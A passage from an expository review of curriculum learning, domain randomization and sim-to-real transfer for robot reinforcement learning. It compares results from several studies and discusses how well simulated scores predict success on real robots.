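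The last stage made the policy worse at hurdles when nothing pushed the robot during the test. The robot covered 58.5% of the course, compared with 79.0% for a policy that had skipped this stage. Tidd and colleagues note that the earlier stages took longest on hurdles, which left the least time to train with large pushes.

A curriculum can also make a policy forget easier environments. The finished policy for gaps covered 72% of the course at the final difficulty, but only 15% when the difficulty was 20% lower. The terrain curriculum had never returned to earlier difficulties. Widening a range reduces this problem because training still includes the easier settings.

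### Conditions from which the robot can recover

*HORIZON* tests the early-signal explanation more directly, on a four-legged robot. After each attempt to widen the ranges, the program checks that episodes last at least 85% of their full length, that the robot follows its commands accurately, and that the policy still performs nearly as well under the previous ranges. If any check fails, the program restores the last saved policy and tries a smaller step or a different group of parameters.

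Policies trained on the hard ranges from the start stalled with short episodes and low success rates, as did policies trained without the return to a saved policy. In 1,509 recorded attempts, the ranges widened over the next three decisions after 86% of the attempts that passed every check, 56% of those that failed only the comparison with the previous ranges, and 16% of those with short episodes. These figures show only a correlation, since a policy that passes every check may simply be a better one.

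Varying more parameters in training did not always help. When all seven groups of parameters shifted beyond realistic values, policies trained with wider ranges for four groups (motors, mass, outside disturbances and centre of mass) succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.1% for policies trained with wider ranges for all seven. The researchers suggest that the extra variation left the robot fewer episodes in which to learn the hard combinations. Seven-group training did better when only friction, inertia or the starting state shifted, which are the three groups that four-group training did not widen.

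### Doors heavier than any in training

Hsiao, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network*, chose environments by predicting where the policy was improving. A Bayesian network is a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. This one links features of the environment, such as the mass of a door, to the skills a robot needs and to its chance of success. The program estimates these skills from recent episodes, then predicts the success rate in other environments, including ones it has not tried. Each environment gets the score

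score = (new estimated success rate − previous estimate)²

If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for a medium door and from 0.9 to 1.0 for a light one, the scores are 0.09 and 0.01. The medium door therefore gets 90% of the new weight, and the program averages the new weights with the previous ones.

A simulated robot arm was trained on doors with mass settings of up to 6, with or without a latch. On an unseen door with a mass setting of 12, its average reward was 240 after training with a curriculum and 150 after training without one. Without the curriculum, training stalled at a policy that moved the arm towards the handle but did not move the door. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that the curriculum helped because the arm learned from light doors without a latch that opening a door earns reward.

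To separate the effect of order from that of variety, the researchers also trained policies on uniformly chosen environments and on a reversed curriculum, which favoured environments where the estimate had changed least. They report that neither set of policies transferred to the heavy door as well as those trained with the guided curriculum, but they show these results only in a plot.

The effects of variety and order are easier to distinguish in a second task, where a two-legged walker crosses pits, stumps and stairs. Both the uniform and the reversed curriculum beat training on the hardest course alone, so variety helped. The guided curriculum did better still, though its results varied more between runs. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports benefits from both variety and order on a similar walker. Its method chooses environments at random for the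 first 8,000 updates to cover a broad range, then concentrates on those where the policy still has something to learn.

### A curriculum that leaves the simulator unchanged

*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) increases the policy's pessimism instead of the range of physical parameters. The policy learns to value its actions as if the next state could be worse than the simulator predicts, and a budget b, measured by KL divergence, limits how much worse. Training uses nominal parameters throughout, so more varied physics cannot explain any gain.

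The table compares ways of setting the budget. In the tests, each physical parameter varied from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value. The figures are mean returns with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds.

| Body | Plain PPO | Fixed high budget | Linear increase | Self-paced increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 386 ± 227 | 478 ± 435 | 134 ± 45 | 935 ± 146 |
| Walker | 611 ± 160 | 293 ± 72 | 512 ± 64 | 636 ± 49 |
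| Hopper | 416 ± 49 | 267 ± 214 | 413 ± 64 | 474 ± 107 |
| Humanoid | 127 ± 9 | 128 ± 11 | 137 ± 12 | 215 ± 113 |

The self-paced increase had the highest average on every body, but it clearly beat plain PPO only on the half cheetah. The linear increase had the lowest average on the half cheetah, so a gradual increase is not enough by itself. All the policies were fairly weak. Even when parameters stayed within 10% of their nominal values, the best hopper policy scored 1,280, compared with about 3,000 in several earlier experiments.

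The self-paced policy may also finish with a smaller budget than the fixed one. In simplified notation, the update is

b_new = b − λ · (g + 2c · (b − b_final))

where g is how much the worst-case return falls per unit of extra budget, c sets the pull towards the final budget, and λ is the step size. The budget stops changing at

b = b_final − g / (2c)

With b_final = 0.2, g = 10 and c = 50, the budget stops at 0.1, half the intended value. The advantage over a fixed budget could therefore come from milder pessimism as well as from increasing the budget gradually.

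### When random order works as well

A grid-world experiment suggests that sorting environments by difficulty can matter less than which environments are available. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), researchers trained agents to cross a grid without stepping on burning tiles, using 30 random sequences of six grids. The success rate on the target grid was 47% with the sequences in random order and 43% with the same grids sorted from easy to hard, a difference of about one sequence in 30.

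A sequence designed to spread difficulty evenly led to 100% success. If the random sequences did not include the target grid, which the description leaves unclear, part of the gap between them and the designed sequence comes from practice on the target. A separate test better supports the use of nearby starting points. Agents that began with the third-hardest grid and worked up succeeded every time, while those that began with the second-hardest never did. Training on the target alone also failed, even with twice as many steps as the successful three-grid sequence.

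Panayiotou and Simsek (2024), in *Curricula for Learning Robust Policies with Factored State Representations in Changing Environments*, found that varying the training environments could be enough to learn a robust policy, without making them harder. Their agent had to cross a frozen lake whose size, holes, start and goal could change between episodes. It observed the distance to the goal from nearby cells instead of an image-like map of the whole grid. After training on one fixed lake, it solved only about a quarter of new ones.

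Training on random lakes from the start led to the best immediate performance on new lakes, though it had an advantage because the test lakes were drawn in the same way. Shuffling 15 stored lakes came close, as did changing only the goal or only the holes. In this task, what the agent observed mattered more than the order of its environments. An agent that saw the whole grid usually failed under random changes, whether it had trained on random lakes or the 15 stored ones.

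*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit from variety when an adversary disturbs the agent. Policies trained against randomly chosen attack strengths could handle a broader range of strengths than policies trained against only one, which became specialized.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared training orders on logic problems. Training from easy to hard favoured performance on the hard problems, while the reverse order favoured the easy ones. Neither order did as well overall as a uniform mixture. This resembles the result for the walking robot that did worse on easier gaps, though logic problems are only weak evidence about robots.

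### The cart and pole under noise

The 2026 study by Xu and Tran offers mixed evidence about curricula. In one comparison, they varied all physical parameters of the cart and pole by up to 10%. They trained one controller with variation that grew over the first 100 episodes, one with the full variation from the start, and one without variation. The table shows the results of 100 simulated trials under severe noise.

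| Training | Mean return | Trials in which the pole reached the upright region |
|---|---|---|
| Growing variation | −2,353 | 88 |
| Full variation from the start | −2,155 | 0 |
| No variation | −2,322 | 83 |

The published results show that the controller with the best mean return never reached the goal, but they also list an average time of 2.88 seconds for it to get there, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The schedule produced 88 successes and training without variation produced 83. This difference is about one standard error, so the schedule had no clear advantage.

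A second comparison varied four parameters by up to 10%. When the variation increased gradually over 500 episodes, the controller succeeded in all 100 trials without noise and in 88 under severe noise. A controller trained without variation succeeded in all 100 trials without noise and in 82 under severe noise. A controller trained with full variation from the start failed every time, even without noise. The gradual increase may therefore have kept randomization from harming training, without making the controller clearly more robust than one trained at nominal values.

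These results come from a single controller per setting. The test mainly measured robustness to noise, because the published margins let the physical parameters vary by at most 0.1%. If training episodes had 700 steps, like the test episodes, the shorter ramp took up only about 2% of the three million training steps.

### What engineers still have to set

Automatic curricula are meant to match the size of perturbations to the policy's progress, which can save engineers from tuning a schedule. Tidd and colleagues tested this with the forces that supported their robot. Reducing these forces after successes let the robot cover 69.5% of the course with gaps, compared with 15.2% when the forces faded at a fixed rate. On hurdles, the figures were 79.0% and 22.8%. On flat ground, the fixed rate did better. The researchers suspect that a rate tuned for each terrain would match or beat their rule,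 but they wanted to avoid that tuning.

Most methods still require engineers to choose what may vary and how far.

| Method | What training adjusts | What engineers set |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | both ends of each range | parameters, two score thresholds, scores per decision, step size |
| DORAEMON | distribution of each parameter | parameters, outer limits, definition of success, success rate α, step limit ε |
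| QARL | randomness of the adversary | minimum return ξ, step limit ε, first and last temperature, maximum force |
| IWOCS | list of difficult settings | uncertainty set, training time per specialist, search settings |
| PAIRED | environments with high estimated regret | permitted environments, training of the second agent |
| Self-paced budget | amount of pessimism | first and final budget, pull c, step size λ |
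| HORIZON | ranges of each parameter group | groups, outer limits, thresholds for the checks, growth rate |
| Bayesian network | choice of environments | environment features, skills, skills each environment needs |

HORIZON's outer limits allow masses from 0.4 to 5 times nominal and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 6. For the door task, Hsiao and colleagues specified in advance that doors at or above a certain mass require a higher level of skill, so an expert still had to judge at what mass the task becomes difficult.

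Even a simple rule involves easily overlooked choices. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), one coefficient between 0 and 1 scales all the randomization ranges. It rises by 0.01 if the robot finishes an episode without falling and its speed error is below 0.4 m/s, and falls by 0.01 otherwise. If the full ranges are too hard, the coefficient settles where about half the episodes succeed, much like DORAEMON with α = 0.5. For it to settle at 80% success, each failure would have to lower it by 0.04 instead. The engineers also set the maximum ranges in advance.

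*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the policy's success to decide when to begin randomization, then widens the ranges at a preset rate towards preset limits.

### One threshold or many ranges

A threshold can be easier to choose than a set of ranges because it describes the task. An engineer may know that a box must end up within 3 cm of its target without knowing how much joint friction the policy can learn to handle. DORAEMON's walker has 13 varied parameters, so a fixed distribution needs 26 limits. DORAEMON also needs outer limits, but they can be wide because training does not have to reach them, whereas a fixed range that is too wide can prevent the policy from learning at all.

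Measuring the agent's success also removes the need to rank environments by hand. In the burning-tile experiment, one grid looked only moderately difficult by the researchers' measure, but an agent trained on it alone failed to learn.

Instead of tuning 26 limits separately, engineers can scale all the ranges by one factor and try three or four values, which takes about as many training runs as trying several curriculum thresholds. This is sometimes the fairer method to compare with a curriculum. A curriculum's main advantage over it is that it can widen the ranges of some parameters more than others.

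A return threshold is a poor way to decide when a curriculum should widen its parameter ranges if return does not reflect success. In Xu and Tran's four-parameter comparison without noise, the controller that always failed had a better mean return than the one that always succeeded. A threshold between the two returns would widen the ranges for the failing controller but not for the successful one. Testing directly whether the pole is upright would avoid this problem.

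Thresholds are also hard to set when the return depends on the parameters. If a robot is penalized more for its motor torques when it carries a heavier load, a fixed threshold may exclude heavy loads that it carries well. Engineers who don't know what return to expect may first have to train a policy at nominal parameters. The pull c in the self-paced method is similarly hard to set. Doubling every reward doubles g, so c must also double for the budget to stop at the same value.

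Whatever success threshold a curriculum uses, training may not cover the conditions a robot will meet. A curriculum that stops widening at loads of 3 kg may have met its threshold, but the policy has had no practice with a 5 kg load. Engineers therefore need to compare the final training ranges with the expected conditions. If the ranges are too narrow, they can accept a lower success rate in training, allow a slower gait or install stronger motors.

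## Tests on real robots

In tests on a real robot, researchers rarely know the true mass and friction, which they set themselves in simulation. Each trial also takes time and wears out the hardware, whereas they can repeat a simulated test thousands of times.

### What changes outside the simulator

Moving a policy to a real robot changes many conditions at once, whereas a simulated sweep changes only one known parameter. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a compound shift in which motors, contacts, delays and camera images all differ from their simulated versions. Peng and colleagues demonstrated part of this shift by sending the same target motion to a real arm and to its simulated model. The joints followed clearly different paths, and some differed more than others. A real trial therefore tests a policy under one unknown set of conditions, which the simulator may not be able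 to reproduce.

Tests on real robots also include few trials. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI ran only ten per policy, too few to measure a success rate precisely.

Most real-robot studies count successes because they can't calculate the full return. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) does use rewards on a real humanoid, but without the terms for the pelvis's position and speed, which the robot has no sensors to measure directly.

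The robot itself can also change between tests. After modifying its robot hand and the simulator, OpenAI retested an old policy for turning a block. The average number of goals it reached on the real hand fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Results on real robots from different years or laboratories are therefore hard to compare, even when the policy is the same.

### Changing the physics on purpose

Some researchers also alter the real system deliberately. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the underside of a puck, which reduced its friction with the table. Raparthy and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers spread lubricant on the table to lower friction and wrapped the object in paper to raise it. OpenAI put a rubber glove on its robot hand.

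Such changes are hard to match to a point in a simulated parameter sweep because they affect several things at once. The contents of the chip packet altered its contact with the table in other ways, and the glove changed the hand's shape as well as its grip. Added weights, such as the 500 g weight in the disturbance-compensation tests described earlier, are more precise. Friction is easy to measure in simple cases. If an object starts to slide when the table is tilted by an angle θ, the coefficient of static friction between them is tan θ, or about 0.31 for 17°.

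### Puck pushing in 2017

The puck-pushing study by Peng and colleagues was an early sign that a policy could transfer to a real arm without careful calibration. The arm had to push a 0.2 kg puck to within 7 cm of a target. In training, the mass of each arm segment varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and joint damping varied from a fifth to twenty times its default.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
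|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, random parameters | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions, random parameters | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, random parameters | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, fixed parameters | 51% | 0% | 10 |

A policy trained without randomization succeeded in half of the simulated episodes but never on the real arm. The recurrent policy outperformed the memoryless one by 22 percentage points on the real arm and by 8 in simulation, but with so few trials, the 22-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. Real episodes lasted 200 control steps, twice as many as training episodes, so the policies may have had more time to correct mistakes than in simulation.

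Peng and colleagues then trained recurrent policies with one source of variation removed.

| Removed from training | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Variation in the arm's masses | 64% | 22 |
| Variation in the puck's friction | 48% | 27 |
| Variation in the time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Varying mass and friction helped, but timing and sensor noise seem to have mattered more. A test that varies only mass and friction would not show whether a policy is sensitive to timing or sensor noise.

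The recurrent policy succeeded 91% of the time with the chip packet attached, about as often as without it. Training had covered friction coefficients from 0.1 to 5, so the lower friction with the packet may well have been within that range.

### The Rubik's Cube hand in 2019

OpenAI ran its block-turning policies, including those trained with Automatic Domain Randomization (ADR), both in simulation and on the real hand. The table shows the average number of goals reached, out of 50.

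| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, tested again | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-tuned ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, middle | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, late | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, first long run | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, second long run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The hand-tuned policy and the late ADR policy trained for the same time with the same settings and scored similarly in simulation. On the real hand, the ADR policy reached about five times as many goals. The gap is 2.8 standard errors, but the comparison includes only one policy of each kind.

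The comparison also favours ADR because OpenAI had tuned the fixed ranges for an older version of the hand and did not retune them. The old policy used the same ranges and had reached 18.8 goals on that older version. The result is good evidence that ADR can replace repeated tuning when the hardware changes, but it doesn't show that ADR beats ranges tuned for the current hardware.

For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the policy only had to carry them out. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as solving it and easier to set up. A full scramble took 43 steps, each of which rotated a face or flipped the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. It had trained for months and relied on sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of the faces. When cameras measured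 the angles instead, the policy completed half of the sequence in two trials and never finished it.

After two weeks of training, policies trained with ADR averaged 3.8 steps and those trained with hand-tuned ranges averaged 1.8, so neither came close to solving the cube. OpenAI also put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The best policy still managed several rotations and flips under each disturbance, but OpenAI did not measure success rates for these tests.

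### Varying friction and motor torque

Raparthy and colleagues tested their self-play curriculum on two small robot arms. One pushed a puck at low, standard and high friction, and the other reached for a target at different motor torques. They trained four policies per method from different seeds and ran each for 25 trials without further training. Few real-robot studies test policies from several seeds, though doing so shows whether a method produces good policies consistently.

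Raparthy and colleagues measured the final distance to the goal instead of counting successes. In both tasks, their policies ended closer to the goal than policies trained on uniformly random parameters, and with less variation. On the puck task, however, their policies did not beat Active Domain Randomization, an earlier method that learns which parameter settings are most useful for training. That comparison is weak because the researchers could not enter their laboratory to repeat the earlier tests under the same conditions.

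### Catching many balls at once

Instead of drawing one set of physical parameters per episode, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, put many objects with different parameters into the same episode. Their robot arm has to catch a ball on a flat plate, from which it can easily bounce or roll off. In the simulator, up to 200 balls arrive with the same position and speed but differ in size, friction and bounciness. They pass through each other, and the plate makes one movement a for all N of them. The policy receives the average reward:

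reward = (1/N) · Σᵢ r(sᵢ, a)

where sᵢ is the position and velocity of ball i relative to the plate. A movement that suits only the least bouncy balls therefore earns little. A separate network compresses the set of balls into a vector of fixed length, so the same policy can later catch a single real ball.

In simulation, policies trained with more balls coped better with balls bouncier than any in training. How the balls were divided among environments also mattered. Under noisy observations, a policy trained with 50 balls in each of 128 environments succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained with the same total of 6,400 balls, each in its own environment.

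Ren and colleagues tested the real arm with four kinds of ball and three ramps that released the balls at different speeds, with five trials per combination. The policy trained with 200 balls caught 41 of 60 (68%), and a policy trained with single balls caught 8 of 60 (13%). The 95% intervals, 56–79% and 7–24%, do not overlap. The 200-ball policy's success still depended strongly on the ball, from 7 of 15 catches with the hardest to 13 of 15 with the easiest.

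Better handling of changed physics explains only part of this lead. The single-ball policy often failed because errors in the measured ball position made the arm jerk. That policy also lacked the separately trained network that compresses the observations, so the two policies differed in more than the number of balls.

### Spinning pens with altered objects

Policies trained in randomized simulation can also fail completely on real robots. In *RoboPSer*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained robot hands to spin pens in ten ways. The policies trained only in simulation failed in all 50 trials of every task, even though the researchers had calibrated the motors, delays and contacts, and had varied the pen's mass in training from half to twice its nominal value. A correction learned from the hand's free motion reduced joint errors by 17.4% when the hand was empty, but changed them by only 0.8%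 when it held a pen. This suggests that errors in the contact model were an important part of the problem.

They then used real trials to correct the policies, improve the simulator and continue reinforcement learning on the real hand. Average success rose to 98%, though this was not zero-shot transfer from simulation. The later tests on altered objects were zero-shot.

In tests of policies for five of the tasks under ten altered conditions, the success rate was at least 80% in five conditions and 50–70% in the other five. One policy succeeded in 47 of 50 trials with a lower-friction object and 50 of 50 with the original. This was a slow rotation task, so the result does not show how lower friction affects the fast spins. Another policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with flexible cylinders.

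Evidence on mass is weaker. One policy rotated a 100 g book-like object, although its real-world training used objects weighing 10–20 g. Demonstrations with L-, C- and T-shaped objects, whose mass is distributed differently, also succeeded. Liu and colleagues did not run repeated trials with these objects, so the success rates are unknown. On a separate set of harder changes, such as a wider cylinder, success without retraining ranged from below 10% to about 50%. Another 250 to 500 attempts on the real hand raised it to 96–100% on seven of these objects.

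### Training on the real robot

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided the gap between simulator and reality by training policies on real robots. The policies first learned from human demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning on the robots. They succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks, including pouring, bowling and folding towels. When the researchers changed the surroundings or the dynamics, the policies succeeded about 90% of the time without retraining.

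If a policy trained in simulation fails on a slippery table, the cause may be the slippery surface or an error in the simulator. RL-100 trained its policies on real robots, so a drop in success after a change is easier to attribute to that change. The result suggests that policies trained this way can tolerate moderate changes, but it doesn't show whether randomized simulation or a curriculum would produce the same robustness. RL-100's 90% is not directly comparable with the 68% for catching balls because the tasks are very different.

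### Whether simulated scores predict real success

Choosing a policy by its simulated score can be a mistake. In a shoe-pushing task in *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025), domain randomization lowered success in simulation from 92% to 87% but raised it on the real robot from 20% to 70%. Each real-robot figure comes from only ten runs, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

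Researchers usually measure agreement between simulation and reality with a correlation coefficient. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) uses the linear (Pearson) correlation between simulated and real performance. A value near 1 means that policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality, while a value near 0 means that the simulator does not help in choosing a policy. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that this measure is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Pearson correlation also does not directly check whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly, which Spearman's correlation does by comparing the simulated and real rankings. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the mean maximum rank violation, which penalizes a wrong order more heavily when the real success rates are further apart.

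In the table above, the simulated and real scores of OpenAI's seven block-turning policies have a Pearson correlation of 0.69 and a Spearman correlation of 0.75. The best and worst policies were the same in both, but the hand-tuned policy ranked third in simulation and sixth in reality. The four main policies of Peng and colleagues had the same order in simulation and reality, as did the five training methods in DORAEMON's box-pushing test.

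Some recent studies report higher correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 for policies that pick up objects. *X2Real* (2026) compared one policy's results across tasks and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 for general manipulation, but 0.74 for all tasks together. In one of these tasks, putting a spoon into a bowl, the policy did well both in simulation and on the real robot but moved differently, so similar success rates do not prove that the simulated motion was right.

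These studies test general-purpose policies on a variety of objects and scenes, so they don't show whether a score from a mass or friction sweep predicts real success. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has a similar limitation. Varying the camera position and table height in training brought the largest gains in both simulation and reality, but neither changes the robot's dynamics.

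### Ranking humanoid policies

Khor and Weng provide more direct evidence on robustness scores. They trained policies for a humanoid in the Isaac Gym simulator, then tested 13 from the later stages of training in a second simulator, MuJoCo. They then ranked the 13 policies by their average reward per step on the real robot as it stepped in place.

| Simulated score | Spearman correlation with the real ranking |
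|---|---|
| Reward during training | negative |
| Ordinary test in MuJoCo | below 0.25 |
| MuJoCo test with a trained adversary | below 0.25 |
| Worst-case estimate | up to 0.55 |

With 13 policies, the rank correlation between a random ranking and the real-robot ranking has a standard error of about 0.29, so neither MuJoCo test clearly predicted the order on the real robot. One likely reason is that the policies were similar, and so hard to rank, because they came from a stage of training when rewards had largely levelled off. OpenAI's seven policies differed much more from one another.

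The worst-case estimate needs no new simulation. It takes the states from the ordinary MuJoCo test, which occur with frequencies q(s), and looks for new frequencies ρ(s) that

minimize Σ ρ(s)·r(s) subject to Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

where r(s) is the reward in state s and k limits how far the frequencies can shift. Suppose a policy earns 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.9, but with k = 2.5 the worst-case estimate is 0.43. A policy that always earns 0.85 keeps its score of 0.85 and moves ahead. The estimate therefore favours consistent policies, much as CVaR does.

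Khor and Weng also prove that this estimate ranks policies at least as well as the ordinary average, provided that the new frequencies never increase the variance of the reward. In the example, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24, so the proof does not hold in general. The experiments offer some support, but the correlation of 0.55 is the best result over several values of k, and engineers would have to choose k before seeing any real results.

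In a second test, five policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs. Instead of modeling these objects, the simulator pushed on the robot's ankles and feet with up to 20 N. The simulated and real rankings matched perfectly under the main reward, but the correlation was −0.3 under a reward that counted only torso stability. With so few policies, neither result is strong evidence, but the contrast shows how much the choice of reward can matter.

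### Using a few real trials to correct the simulator

Real data can improve predictions of transfer without a full set of hardware tests. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020) trains a dynamics model alongside each policy and tests that model on a fixed set of recorded real motions. The model's score correlated strongly with the policy's real performance. It also predicted which randomization settings would transfer well, so researchers could use it to compare training ranges.

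Another method, which *Physical AI* describes, runs a small number of matched trials in simulation and on the robot to estimate the simulator's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success ≈ simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the matched trials

If a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated trials, but in the matched trials it succeeds 75% of the time in simulation and 60% on the robot, subtracting the 15-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 65%. According to *Physical AI*, this approach needs 20–25% fewer hardware trials than real testing alone for an interval of similar width. A bias measured with a light load may not apply to a heavy one, so researchers have to check the correction again whenever the policy or the conditions change.
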